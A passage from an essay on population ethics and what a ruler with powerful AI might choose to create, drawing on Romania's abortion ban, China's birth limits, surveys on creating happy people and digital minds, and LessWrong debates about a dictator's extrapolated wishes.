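| 0.75 (South Korea, 2024) | shrinks by 62.5% | one person left after about 700 years |

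A small difference in family size therefore determines whether the universe ends up full or empty. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, barely above replacement and falling, and the United Nations expects the population to peak in the 2080s at around 10.3 billion. The table is not a forecast over thousands of years, but it shows that people who want two children, or slightly fewer, would not fill the universe.

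The number of children a ruler has hardly affects the eventual number of descendants. If a ruler had two children and each later generation doubled in size, the ruler would have $10^{30}$ descendants after about 3,000 years. A ruler who began with a thousand children would reach the same number only 270 years sooner.

Travel speed would soon limit growth more than the birth rate, because a population that keeps doubling outgrows the stars its ships can reach. At Newberry's estimate of about 20 quintillion people per star, $10^{30}$ people would need some 50 billion stars, a good part of the Milky Way. Reaching that many would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light.

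Once settlers have filled the space behind them, the population can grow only as fast as the region they have reached. Its volume is proportional to the cube of the time $t$ since they set out, if they expand in all directions at a steady speed through evenly spread stars. Over a 30-year generation it grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{t + 30}{t}\right)^3 \approx 1 + \frac{90}{t}.$$

After a million years, the growth rate is 0.009% per generation, so the average couple would need only 2.0002 surviving children. Four per couple would be far too many.

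### What family feeling would have to be like

A small minority who want large families could fill the universe this way. Suppose that 10,000 people have four children per couple and pass on the habit, while everyone else slowly dies out. They would need about 86 doublings to reach $10^{30}$, which takes only 600 years longer than if all ten billion people had done the same. Large families would become more common because people who wanted them left more descendants. This is probably the best reason to expect low fertility to end eventually, if children tend to want families about as large as their parents did.

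But as with Hanson's colonists, selection works only if nobody at the centre stops it. A ruler with secure control who disliked crowds, or feared that a growing population would be harder to control, could limit births or refuse to let ships leave. So the population will keep growing only if the ruler wants it to, or at least doesn't mind.

Family feeling gives a ruler little reason to fill the universe with descendants. Parents usually love the children they know, but care somewhat less about grandchildren and much less about descendants a thousand years away. If the ruler's descendants have children with outsiders, the ruler's expected share of their genes halves each generation. After ten generations it is about one part in a thousand, and after 66 most descendants would have inherited no DNA from the ruler. A ruler who still cared about them would need a reason that applied almost equally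 to strangers.

A ruler who didn't age would also need heirs less and have more reason to fear them. Moulay Ismail's sons fought over Morocco for about thirty years after his death, and if he had lived forever, some of them might have fought him. Sending children to distant galaxies would remove the danger, but the ruler would never see them again, and most people who want children want them nearby.

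A ruler who wanted very many children could have them more easily if they were digital, since there would be no pregnancies and no limit on how many the ruler could have in a day. The ruler could have a million and give each one a long and happy life on the energy of a single star. Wanting children would give the ruler a reason to use other stars only if the ruler wanted the next billion children about as much as the first few, or let the children have families of their own and kept giving them new stars.

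## Two states that set the size of their populations

Besides fathering children themselves, rulers can change how many children their subjects have. Two communist governments did this with unusual force, in opposite directions. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, pushed births up from 1966 until his fall in 1989. China's leaders pushed births down for more than forty years and are now trying to raise them again. The two governments' reasons are evidence of whether rulers want people for their own sake or only for what those people can do for their rulers.

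### Romania's Decree 770

In the mid-1960s Romanian women were having about 1.9 children each, and abortion was their main form of birth control. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows notes that any local clinic would perform one for about $2. There were four abortions for every live birth.

In October 1966, without warning, Ceaușescu issued Decree 770, which outlawed most abortions. It made exceptions for women over 45, women with more than four children, risky pregnancies, and pregnancies from rape or incest (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026, *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions*). Women had to undergo gynaecological examinations, the state security police investigated suspected abortions, and doctors who performed illegal ones could go to prison. Married couples who had no child within two years paid extra income tax unless they had a medical certificate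 of infertility.

The government also stopped importing contraceptives and offered parents a little money. Mothers got a single grant of about $85, roughly a month's wage, and the monthly child allowance went up by $3 (Pop-Eleches 2009, *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*).

At first the decree nearly doubled the birth rate. Between 1966 and 1967, births per thousand people rose from 14.3 to 27.4, and the total fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7. Most of the increase disappeared within three or four years, as couples adapted and illegal abortions multiplied. Fertility then stayed somewhat above the levels in Hungary, Bulgaria and Russia for almost 20 years.

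How many extra people this produced is less clear than the jump suggests. If $f(a,t)$ is the number of births per woman of age $a$ in year $t$, the total fertility rate for that year is

$$\text{TFR}_t = \sum_a f(a,t),$$

while the number of children that women born in year $b$ have over their whole lives is

$$C_b = \sum_a f(a,\,b+a).$$

The first sum combines women of different ages in one year, and the second follows the same women as they get older. A woman who had an unplanned baby in 1968 raised the total fertility rate for 1968. If she later avoided a pregnancy she would otherwise have chosen, her lifetime total stayed the same.

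Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, think this is mostly what happened. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), they compare Romania with Bulgaria and find no large, lasting rise in Romanian women's lifetime fertility relative to Bulgarian women's. Stone (2026), in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, objects that one neighbour is too few and that women's exposure to the decree depended on their age in 1967. He compares Romania with several nearby countries and measures exposure by weighting each year by how easily women of that age can conceive. On this measure, the most exposed Romanian women had more children than women of the same age in any of the other countries.

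Pop-Eleches also finds a lasting increase of about half a child per woman among those who spent most of their fertile years under the decree. That is a large effect, but less than a third of the one-year jump. Stone credits some of the increase to the payments, because fifth births rose by 53% between 1966 and 1970 even though women with four children could still get a legal abortion. But fourth births had tripled, so part of the rise in fifth births might be due to more women having four children.

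The decree killed many women. *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* puts Romania's maternal deaths in 1989 at 170 per 100,000 live births, the highest rate in Europe, and attributes 87% of them to complications of abortion, which leaves about 22 per 100,000 from all other causes. Parents who couldn't cope also gave up their children. Köksal and colleagues cite an unofficial estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 children were abandoned or lived in institutions, where staff were scarce, hygiene was poor, and disease and developmental disabilities were common.

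According to Köksal and colleagues, Ceaușescu mainly wanted to reproduce the labour force. Meadows agrees that he wanted more workers and adds that he was not moved by concern for families or unborn children. Stone mentions his ambition to make his country great. The state of the orphanages fits these accounts. Romania was poor, so neglect alone doesn't prove indifference, but a government that valued children for their own sake would be unlikely to keep forcing women to have them while failing to look after the ones it had.

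After Ceaușescu's execution, Romania's new government immediately repealed the abortion ban. Fertility fell by 30%, and in 1990 the country of 22 million people had a million abortions.

### China's one-child policy

China's communist leaders at first viewed a large population more favourably. Mao Zedong wrote in 1949, "It is a very good thing that China has a big population", and argued that production could solve any problem it caused. By 1957 he was complaining that humankind had plans for making cloth, tables and steel but "no plan for producing humans". *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) collects these remarks and shows that coercion began in the early 1970s, well before the one-child policy. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles, and some factories had quotas for births as well as for goods.

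China's fertility fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1977, but the new leader, Deng Xiaoping, wanted it lower still. Thornton's *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* describes how Deng's target of $1,000 of income per person by 2000 led scientists to propose a ceiling of 1.2 billion people. A team under Song Jian, a missile scientist, then applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. They estimated China's "optimal" population a century later, given its resources and expected development, then worked backwards to the birth policy that would reach it. They concluded that every couple would have to stop at one child.

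Song and a colleague also projected that China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 if women had three children each, but women were already having fewer than that. In September 1980 the Communist Party projected in an open letter to its members that, at 2.2 children per couple, China would have 1.3 billion people after 20 years and 1.5 billion after 40.

In the letter, according to Zuo and Yang's *Time to drop the one-child policy*, the party said it wanted to slow population growth so that the country could save and invest more, raise living standards and use fewer natural resources. It warned that 1.3 billion people would have little more than 1 mu (about 667 square metres) of farmland each, making it very hard to grow 400 kilograms of grain per person. Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, describes the whole policy as an attempt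 to engineer national wealth, power and global standing.

The policy worked badly at first. By 1982 the birth rate was more than 25% above its 1978 level, partly because families farming their own plots wanted more workers and could claim more land. From the mid-1980s most rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl. Enforcement became much more effective in the 1990s, after the central government made officials' careers depend on meeting birth targets. Fines for an extra child were typically two to seven years' income.

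### How many births it prevented

Chinese officials have often boasted that birth limits prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues reject the number. They calculate that as much as three quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy, and attribute most of the later fall to economic development. Critics of the official claim have estimated that the policy itself prevented about 100 million births.

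Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, defends a figure close to the official one. Goodkind starts with China's population in 1970, replaces its later birth rates with those of other countries whose fertility began at a similar level, and projects the population forward. With Vietnam's birth rates, China would have had 360 million more people in 2015. With the average of 16 countries that the critics had chosen, it would have had 520 million more, and Goodkind attributes 400 million of those to the one-child policy. Both totals roughly double by 2060, because the additional people would have had children of their own.

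Even the critics' estimate of 100 million is larger than the population of Germany. Some of the disagreement is about when to start counting. The 1970s campaign was also coercive, as Whyte and colleagues insist, so the total effect of forced birth limits since 1970 could well be in the hundreds of millions. The effect of the one-child policy alone is harder to estimate, because it depends on how far growing wealth would have reduced fertility anyway. Goodkind answers that China's fertility became very low two or three decades earlier than its income would predict.

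On the total view, those missing lives are a loss if they would have been worth living, and that loss has to be weighed against whatever everyone else gained. The officials counted the missing lives as an achievement, and even told international meetings how much carbon those people would have emitted.

### From one child to three

According to Whyte, the original goal was to end population growth and then to shrink the population substantially by the second half of this century. China's population began to shrink in 2022, after the government had stopped wanting it to. The government had let all couples have two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose by about 2 million in 2016, to 18.5 million, and then fell almost every year.

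Since 2025 the government has paid parents 300 yuan (about $44) a month for each child under three. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) reports 25.16 million recipients this year and an expected cost of about 110 billion yuan. Hospital births are becoming free in 28 provincial-level regions. The government has also started taxing condoms, and in September 2026 the health minister promised more affordable nurseries near homes and workplaces, as People's Daily Online's *China to create more friendly environment for childbearing with better childcare services* (2026) reports.

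These incentives have not reversed the fall. China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, compared with 9.54 million births the year before, according to official figures in Caixin Global (2026). The working-age population shrank by 6.6 million, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). The subsidy totals 10,800 yuan over three years, about 2% of the average cost of raising a child to 17, which one Chinese report puts at 538,000 yuan. Thornton quotes an online joke that calls such payments a "50 yuan coupon for a Lamborghini". She argues that the Chinese state is much better at forbidding births than at making people want children, and that parents learned to spend heavily on a single child over decades of one-child families.

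The reasons for wanting more births resemble the earlier reasons for wanting fewer. A government white paper of May 2025 made support for fertility part of national security, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a goal of stabilising the number of newborns as the population ages. Over 75 years, Chinese leaders have treated a large population as a strength, then as a danger, and now as a strength again, but they have nearly always wanted a rich and powerful country. Someone who valued extra people for their own sake would have had a reason to want more births throughout.

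### Whether anyone wanted the people themselves

In the Chinese case, the open letter's argument about grain and living standards was partly about giving people better lives. But it applied to people who would exist anyway and was a reason to have fewer others, so it is closer to the average view than to the total view. Zuo and Yang point out that it also left out the possibility that having the children they want matters more to parents than a higher income.

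Mao's 1949 remark comes closest to praising a large population for its own sake, but he made it while arguing about whether overpopulation had caused China's revolution, and he was soon calling for fewer births. In Romania, the exceptions for rape and dangerous pregnancies suggest some regard for women, but nothing in the decree suggests that Ceaușescu thought a new life was good for the person living it.

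The Romanian and Chinese governments both depended on their subjects' work, so we can only infer from them how a ruler served by machines would act. AI systems could end that dependence, and a ruler of everything would have no rival states. Most of the two governments' reasons for controlling population would then disappear.

| Reason | Effect on the number wanted | For a ruler with machines and no rivals |
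|---|---|---|
| Workers | more (Romania) | machines do the work |
| Balance between old and young | more (China now) | machines can look after the old |
| National power | more (Romania), fewer (China in 1980) | no other state to compete with |
| Savings for investment | fewer (China in 1980) | machines can build whatever the ruler wants |
| Grain and farmland per person | fewer (China in 1980) | one star could support quintillions of people |
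| Resources and pollution | fewer (China in 1980) | matters only at enormous numbers, or if the ruler wants the matter for something else |

The ruler would not need to force women to have children to staff the factories, or to prevent births because grain was short. But a ruler who didn't fully trust the machines might still keep the population down for fear of an uprising like the one that ended Ceaușescu's rule.

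That leaves the things a ruler wants for their own sake, which could be company, admirers, descendants or the happiness of strangers. National greatness is hard to classify. If Ceaușescu wanted a large nation only to stand up to Moscow, machines would have served him better. But if he liked the idea of ruling a great many Romanians, he might have kept wanting more of them if he had a galaxy to put them in. His record gives little reason to expect that he would have made them happy.

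Two cases are too few to show how common such wishes are. Both governments ran planned economies, in which officials were used to treating people as an input to production, and both countries were poor enough for concerns about food and labour to crowd out others. The governments' public reasons may also differ from their private ones. The open letter was meant to persuade party members, and accounts of Ceaușescu's motives come mostly from later writers. China's party leaders and their scientists made its policy together, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them would have done alone. Both governments also depended on parents, who could evade a ban or ignore a subsidy. A ruler who could create digital minds directly would need nobody's cooperation, so a wish for more people that was too weak to change millions of families' plans might still lead that ruler to fill a galaxy.

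## What people say about creating more happy people

Psychologists have asked ordinary people whether it would be good for more happy people to exist. If a ruler had ordinary human values, these survey answers would be the nearest thing to a measurement of what those values imply. *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, reports nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans.

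In two of the experiments, participants rated how a world changes when one more person joins it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person to a million people with neutral lives scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. Participants therefore thought adding a happy life was about as good as adding a miserable one was bad. This fits the total view much better than Narveson's idea that we are neutral about making happy people.

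The second experiment varied how many people already existed. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in an empty world but only 4.74 in a world of ten billion, so an extra person seemed to matter less when the population was larger.

In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the evaluator Stijn Bruers is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. This is a serious worry here because a ruler could choose almost any population. Reinstein, who managed the evaluation, calls the 2022 paper a strong start that needs follow-up.

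### Larger civilisations

In another experiment, participants compared two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. Both would last for millions of years on several Earth-like planets, with no shortages or overcrowding. Some participants read that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and others read that everyone was unhappy. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

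| Population sizes | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants in research by Caviola and colleagues preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. Aversion to unhappy populations, however, grew with their size. A ruler with these values would have a stronger reason to avoid filling the universe with unhappy people than to fill it with happy ones.

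Earlier work by the economist Spears had similar results. Caviola and colleagues report that 46% of his participants thought a larger population was better than a smaller one when the lives were excellent, and 35% thought so when the lives were merely good. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Some of his participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, and so did some of Caviola's, even though Caviola's had accepted that there would be none.

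The figure of 1.5 million is weaker evidence against a ruler filling the universe than it seems, because the question was about a single civilisation and left open whether there were others. One civilisation of that size around each of $10^{22}$ stars would add up to $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ people, slightly more than in future C. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants would have liked or hated that idea.

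### A thousand blissful people or a billion happy ones

In one experiment, participants faced a choice very close to the one between the small court and the full universe. They compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger civilisation at a lower level, where 100 is the best bliss imaginable and 0 is neutral. Half were told to answer quickly and follow their gut, and half to think long and hard. Scores above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

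| Larger civilisation | Its total happiness, compared with the smaller one | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People were willing to give up a little average happiness for a much larger population, but at level 50 they preferred the population of a thousand to one of a billion. Reflection, which lasted minutes at most, moved every score slightly towards the larger civilisation, but it changed which civilisation people favoured only at level 70.

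The levels of 100 and 50 are the same as in futures A and B, but B has $10^{30}$ people, $10^{21}$ times as many as the largest civilisation in the experiment. Among the reflective participants, the score rose by 0.27 as the population grew from 100,000 to a billion. If each further tenfold increase added the same average amount, $10^{30}$ people would score about 5, clearly better than the thousand. But most of that rise came before the population reached a million. Extrapolating only from the rise between a million and a billion gives $10^{30}$ people a score just under 4, about as good as the thousand. Neither extrapolation is very reliable.

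The flat scores may partly reflect *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to respond too little to differences between large numbers. In a 1992 study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Someone who can't picture a billion people may give the same answer for a million without having decided that the extra people don't matter. But a ruler's imagination would have the same limits, and a ruler who went by gut feeling might well treat a thousand galaxies much the same as one.

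In a related experiment, participants chose between 4,000 people at happiness level 60 and 6,000 at level 40, which have the same total happiness. They strongly preferred the smaller, happier group. Only 35% could work out that group's total happiness, but participants who got the sums right answered in much the same way as the rest, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the preference.

Because they focused on averages, participants tended to think that a world of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, would be better with another 1,000 people at −90. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who would be less unhappy than the average, participants said it was bad. People don't seem to have consistent values that a ruler could follow, and what the ruler builds could depend on how the question is worded.

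### Approving of a world and creating it

Participants wanted a world to have more happy people than unhappy ones before they would call it good. In the first experiment, the happy people were described as feeling as if they were falling in love, and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. On average, participants wanted about 75% of people to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or three happy people for each unhappy one. When both feelings were mild and equal in strength, the average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

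In preliminary studies by Caviola and colleagues, participants required a higher proportion of happy people when asked whether they would push a button to create a population than when they only had to judge it. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports an average of roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one in the button version. The organisation campaigns against suffering, and the result comes from a pilot, so the exact ratio may not hold up. But a ruler would be in the same position as the person pushing the button, and one who insisted on 100 to 1 would leave the universe empty unless at least 99% of its people were going to be happy. A ruler who could design the minds could probably meet that condition.

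People give up nothing when they push an imaginary button, whereas a ruler would have to give up some other use of the galaxies. Forethought's model depends on the ratio of how much a person values self-sims to how much they value happy strangers. The experiments suggest that many people value happy strangers at least a little, but they don't measure that ratio. Someone could rate a new happy life 5 out of 7 and still value a galaxy of their own copies a billion times as much as a galaxy of happy strangers.

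Surveys about humanity's long-term growth are scarcer. The Center for Reducing Suffering suspects that people would want a large surplus of happiness before settling other planets too, but says studies that ask this directly would help. The nearest evidence is about extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. On the total view, the step from 80% to 100% is by far the worst, because it also prevents all later lives. Most people disagreed unless the question drew their attention to the long-term future or told them it would be extremely good. Most people don't seem to think about future generations by default, but they can be brought to care about them fairly easily.

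### Whether people believe in digital minds

Most of the people a ruler could create would be digital, and the experiments above did not mention digital people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as perceiving things and having feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The public's median estimates were a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience and a 60% chance that one would by 2100. The researchers' median estimates were 1% and 70%.

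Specialists give similar odds. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will create one by 2100. Many expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to grow quickly once the first one exists.

The Sentience Institute, a research group, has tracked American opinion since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results from late 2024. In a nationally representative sample, 35% said sentient AI is possible, 25% said it is not and 40% were unsure. A ruler picked at random from that sample would have a one in four chance of being someone who thinks digital minds can never feel anything.

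Pauketat and colleagues also put the questions to users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and their answers differed significantly from the public's on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users were more educated and more liberal, and showed less moral concern for AI. Caviola and colleagues recruited one of their samples through Prolific and the rest through a similar site, so their averages might also differ from the public's.

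### Whether people want digital minds, and whether their welfare counts

In the representative AIMS sample, 66% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, only 31% agreed with a government ban, and 41% disagreed. But 41% of that sample agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Support depends heavily on the wording, but in both surveys a large share of people would rather such minds did not exist.

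Much of this opposition may come from fear. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than ones without it. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found that people who were more worried about AI tended to care less about how it was treated. A ruler with secure control over AI would have less to fear, so ordinary people's support for a ban is weak evidence that they would refuse to create digital minds if they had that control. Some reluctance could remain, though, because the 2023 survey also found general opposition to uploading human minds to computers. A ruler who shared that opposition might not want to be digital.

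People are generous about the welfare of sentient AI when the question is abstract. In the first AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute found that about 75% of Americans with an opinion thought sentient AIs deserved respect, while 48% would include them in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) urges some caution about these figures because an earlier institute survey on factory farming failed to replicate.

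Concern for AI welfare looks much weaker next to other priorities. Dreksler and colleagues found far less support for protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience than for protecting animals or the environment. Support was closer to that for protecting businesses. In *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, Will, Mitch and colleagues describe a Clearer Thinking study in which 403 Americans ranked AI suffering last among 16 concerns about AI. They also describe five studies by Ali Ladak and collaborators on *substratism*, the tendency to value a mind less because it isn't biological. People who scored higher on substratism were more likely to put humans before AIs in moral dilemmas and charity decisions. These decisions resemble a ruler's choice more than questions about respect do, because helping one group means giving up something for the other.

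### Why a ruler's view of digital minds matters

None of these surveys sampled people who rule the world, and a person who seizes absolute power is unlikely to have average views. If the ruler gained power by controlling AI, the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey might be a slightly better guide than the public. Only 17% of them thought developers should never build AI with subjective experience, and 59% disagreed. But they were also less inclined than the public to think that a capable AI must feel something. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, whereas most researchers did not think so for any task on the list. The researchers are still a limited guide to someone who would seize power, because they were chosen for having published at AI conferences or in a leading journal, and only 6% of those who received the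 invitation took part.

A ruler who cared about strangers but counted only biological humans might use every star to support them. By Newberry's estimates, this would still create only a billionth as many lives as the stars could support digitally.

A ruler who thought digital minds felt nothing would have no moral reason to avoid creating them. The ruler might use them as cheap workers, or as the defeated enemies in a simulated war. If the ruler was wrong and created a billionth of the possible digital lives, each with a welfare of −50, then on the total view their misery would cancel out the happiness of a universe full of biological humans, each with a welfare of 50.

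The median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Even an open-minded ruler with that threshold would ignore minds that had an even chance of suffering. On the total view, $10^{30}$ such minds, each with welfare −50 if it suffers, would be as bad in expectation as $5 \times 10^{29}$ minds certain to suffer that much.

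## What a ruler would want after long reflection

The people in those surveys thought about their answers for minutes at most. A ruler with secure control could think for a million years and, by Ord's figures, lose only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. Two 2026 debates on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, were about where that much thinking might lead.

The first debate uses *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, an idea that Yudkowsky published in 2004. A person's CEV is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were wiser. Yudkowsky proposed CEV for humanity as a whole, and "coherent" refers mainly to combining many people's wishes, but the debaters apply the term to a single person.

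### Putin with nothing to fear

In April, Oliver Habryka (2026), who runs LessWrong, applied the idea to one dictator in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He imagines a Putin who has everything he wants, faces no threat to his rule, and can learn any fact and make himself smarter and wiser. Habryka's best guess is that this Putin would want what the vast majority of humans would want, a world full of flourishing beings. They might be copies of him, his children or strange new minds. Habryka doesn't assume that all intelligent minds end up agreeing, and he expects most animals and most AI systems to end up wanting something quite different.

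Much of Habryka's case is about why dictators are cruel now. A dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whether or not he enjoys it. Putin probably loves being admired, but his admirers don't have to suffer for that. Habryka also thinks people exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are. He guesses that Putin is only at about the 90th percentile for evil, because reaching the top mostly takes competence. Putin has friends, and almost certainly people he loves and wishes well.

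A ruler might still want revenge. He could keep an enemy alive on the old Earth and torture him for ever, and he could do the same to thousands of others. But for this to outweigh the good he did elsewhere, Habryka argues, he would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of the enemy, and few people would want that. Hatred usually has a limited number of targets, whereas good wishes can extend to as many people as there is room for. On the total view, the value of the future is

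$$V = Nw - Ht$$

where $N$ people flourish with welfare $w$ each and $H$ victims each suffer an amount $t$. Habryka's argument is that $N$ grows with the ruler's resources and $H$ does not.

Suppose the ruler tortures 1,000 enemies for a trillion years, and a century of torturing one person has a value of −5,000, enough to cancel out a hundred very good lives. The suffering comes to $10^3 \times 10^{10} \times 5{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{16}$, which is one part in $10^{15}$ of the value of future B, the full universe. One commenter rejects this kind of sum and would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows.

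### A small bubble of activity

In the main reply, the commenter Thane Ruthenis doubted that a selfish person's wish for company keeps growing. Such a ruler might not care to create a civilisation that spans the cosmos, and might instead store most of the resources within reach to prolong his own life. He might keep only a small bubble of activity around himself, where people would live and die at his whim.

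In the formula, $N$ then stops growing too, and the victims start to matter. Suppose the bubble holds a million courtiers who live for a trillion years, and each century of a courtier's life is worth 100. Their total welfare is $10^6 \times 10^{10} \times 100 = 10^{18}$, and 20,000 victims would cancel it. Ruthenis wrote that, in expectation, Putin getting control of very powerful AI would be worse than extinction.

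This argument applies even to a ruler who is callous but not cruel, because someone with no wish to hurt anyone could still leave the galaxies empty. Ruthenis thinks that politics selects mainly for callousness, and doubts that Putin is even at the 90th percentile for evil, if evil means actively wanting others to suffer.

Habryka answered that the vast majority of people want children and want their children to have children, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos. But rulers and billionaires have shown little sign of wanting ever more descendants, so his argument is stronger if a ruler only has to allow population growth, because a minority who wanted large families could then fill the cosmos.

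The bubble argument also has a weakness. Most reachable galaxies are too far away for their fuel to prolong a ruler's life, so he would leave them empty only out of indifference. Even a slight preference for having people live there could change his mind.

### Admirers who feel nothing

Habryka thinks a ruler is unlikely to fill the universe with suffering by accident, because a mind built for one purpose would contain only what that purpose requires. Some people worry that it would happen the way farmers cause animals to suffer to produce meat. But the ideal cow for meat production would be a mass of fat and muscle cells, with no brain that could suffer. Similarly, a perfect admirer or a perfect enemy to defeat might have so little in common with a person that it couldn't suffer either.

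One commenter asked why the argument applies only to bad things. A ruler who fills the universe with happy people has to care about their actual happiness, just as a torturer has to care about pain. If a ruler wants company only for what it does for him, the ideal companion may be as unfeeling as the ideal cow. On the total view, a galaxy of unfeeling admirers is worth nothing. So if Habryka is right about specialised minds, a vain ruler is less likely to create a hell, but more likely to create something that looks like a civilisation but contains no one who feels anything.

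Another commenter sorted wishes by whether people would keep them if fulfilling them stopped feeling good. Most people would stop watching films they didn't enjoy, but parents look after their children even when it is miserable. The commenter thought lording it over others is more like watching films, so a sadist could have the pleasure without any victims. The same distinction applies to kindness. Someone who wants billions of people to be happy needs those people to exist, but someone who just likes feeling loved by them could have the feeling without them. Habryka would be surprised if most people settled for the feeling alone.

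### Hatred without a limit

Other commenters disputed the claim that hatred has few targets. One described a man who hates Bob so obsessively that no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as he can, the man can only hurt him more by making another Bob. Habryka replied that this seems more like a dysfunctional loop than something people would endorse on reflection. The commenter agreed that some people would be glad to lose the urge, but said others would realise that Bob would suffer less without it, and would be careful to reflect only in ways that kept it.

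A ruler might also enjoy cruelty for its own sake and explore new kinds of it the way other people explore art. Habryka agrees that this would be much worse, but puts the chance that Putin is such a person at about 3%.

Ruthenis raised a more ordinary possibility. A religious zealot who wants sinners in hell might stop wanting this after learning that there is no God. But if the zealot has come to value their idea of a just world with a hell in it for its own sake, they could still want sinners in hell after losing the belief.

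### The order in which a ruler learns things

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a longer reply posted on the same forum on 6 May, starts with a problem in the definition of CEV. If a person gains both perfect knowledge and the power to change their own mind, the result may depend on which comes first.

In the example, if Hitler first learned economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that the Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and give up his antisemitism in embarrassment. If he instead first learned to control his own mind, he might worry about losing his convictions and fix them permanently, so that later discovering they rested on a mistake would not change them.

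The post estimates that very roughly 5% to 50% of people are "CEV-monsters", who would go on hurting others even when they felt perfectly safe. It expects a higher share among the powerful, because people rising to power must often either hurt someone or miss an opportunity, and nice people miss more of them. The writer adds a third group, the "CEV-insane", who would destroy what everyone, including themselves, values. Such a ruler might decide that death gives life its meaning and make everyone mortal, or conclude that life is suffering and end it. The writer thinks good people will use their new powers to stay good, but people who don't care about others will see no reason to start caring.

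One of the critics in the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* distinguished harm that grows with the population from harm that doesn't. This commenter could perhaps believe that 5% of people or more would take permanent revenge on particular enemies in an otherwise pleasant universe, but thought that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection, because most religious and political hatreds rest on factual mistakes.

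Another commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure, and that the share is perhaps 10% among those who might gain absolute power. A third doubted that a hard climb to power favours people who enjoy hurting others, comparing it to baseball, where players have to run to get on base but people who love running tend to take up other sports.

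A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's paper already allows for the problem that a person's extrapolated wishes may depend on the order in which they learn things. The paper uses the word *spread* for cases in which those wishes could come out in several ways, and the procedure is meant to consider all of them. The definition may therefore still work, though it leaves open how much weight each version should get. This doesn't help with an actual ruler, who will learn things in only one order.

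### Secure power as a moral influence

Later in 2026 the alignment researcher Seth Herd and a LessWrong writer who posts as cousin_it debated how dangerous it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They privately exchanged and revised drafts for about ten rounds until both were willing to publish, though neither had changed sides.

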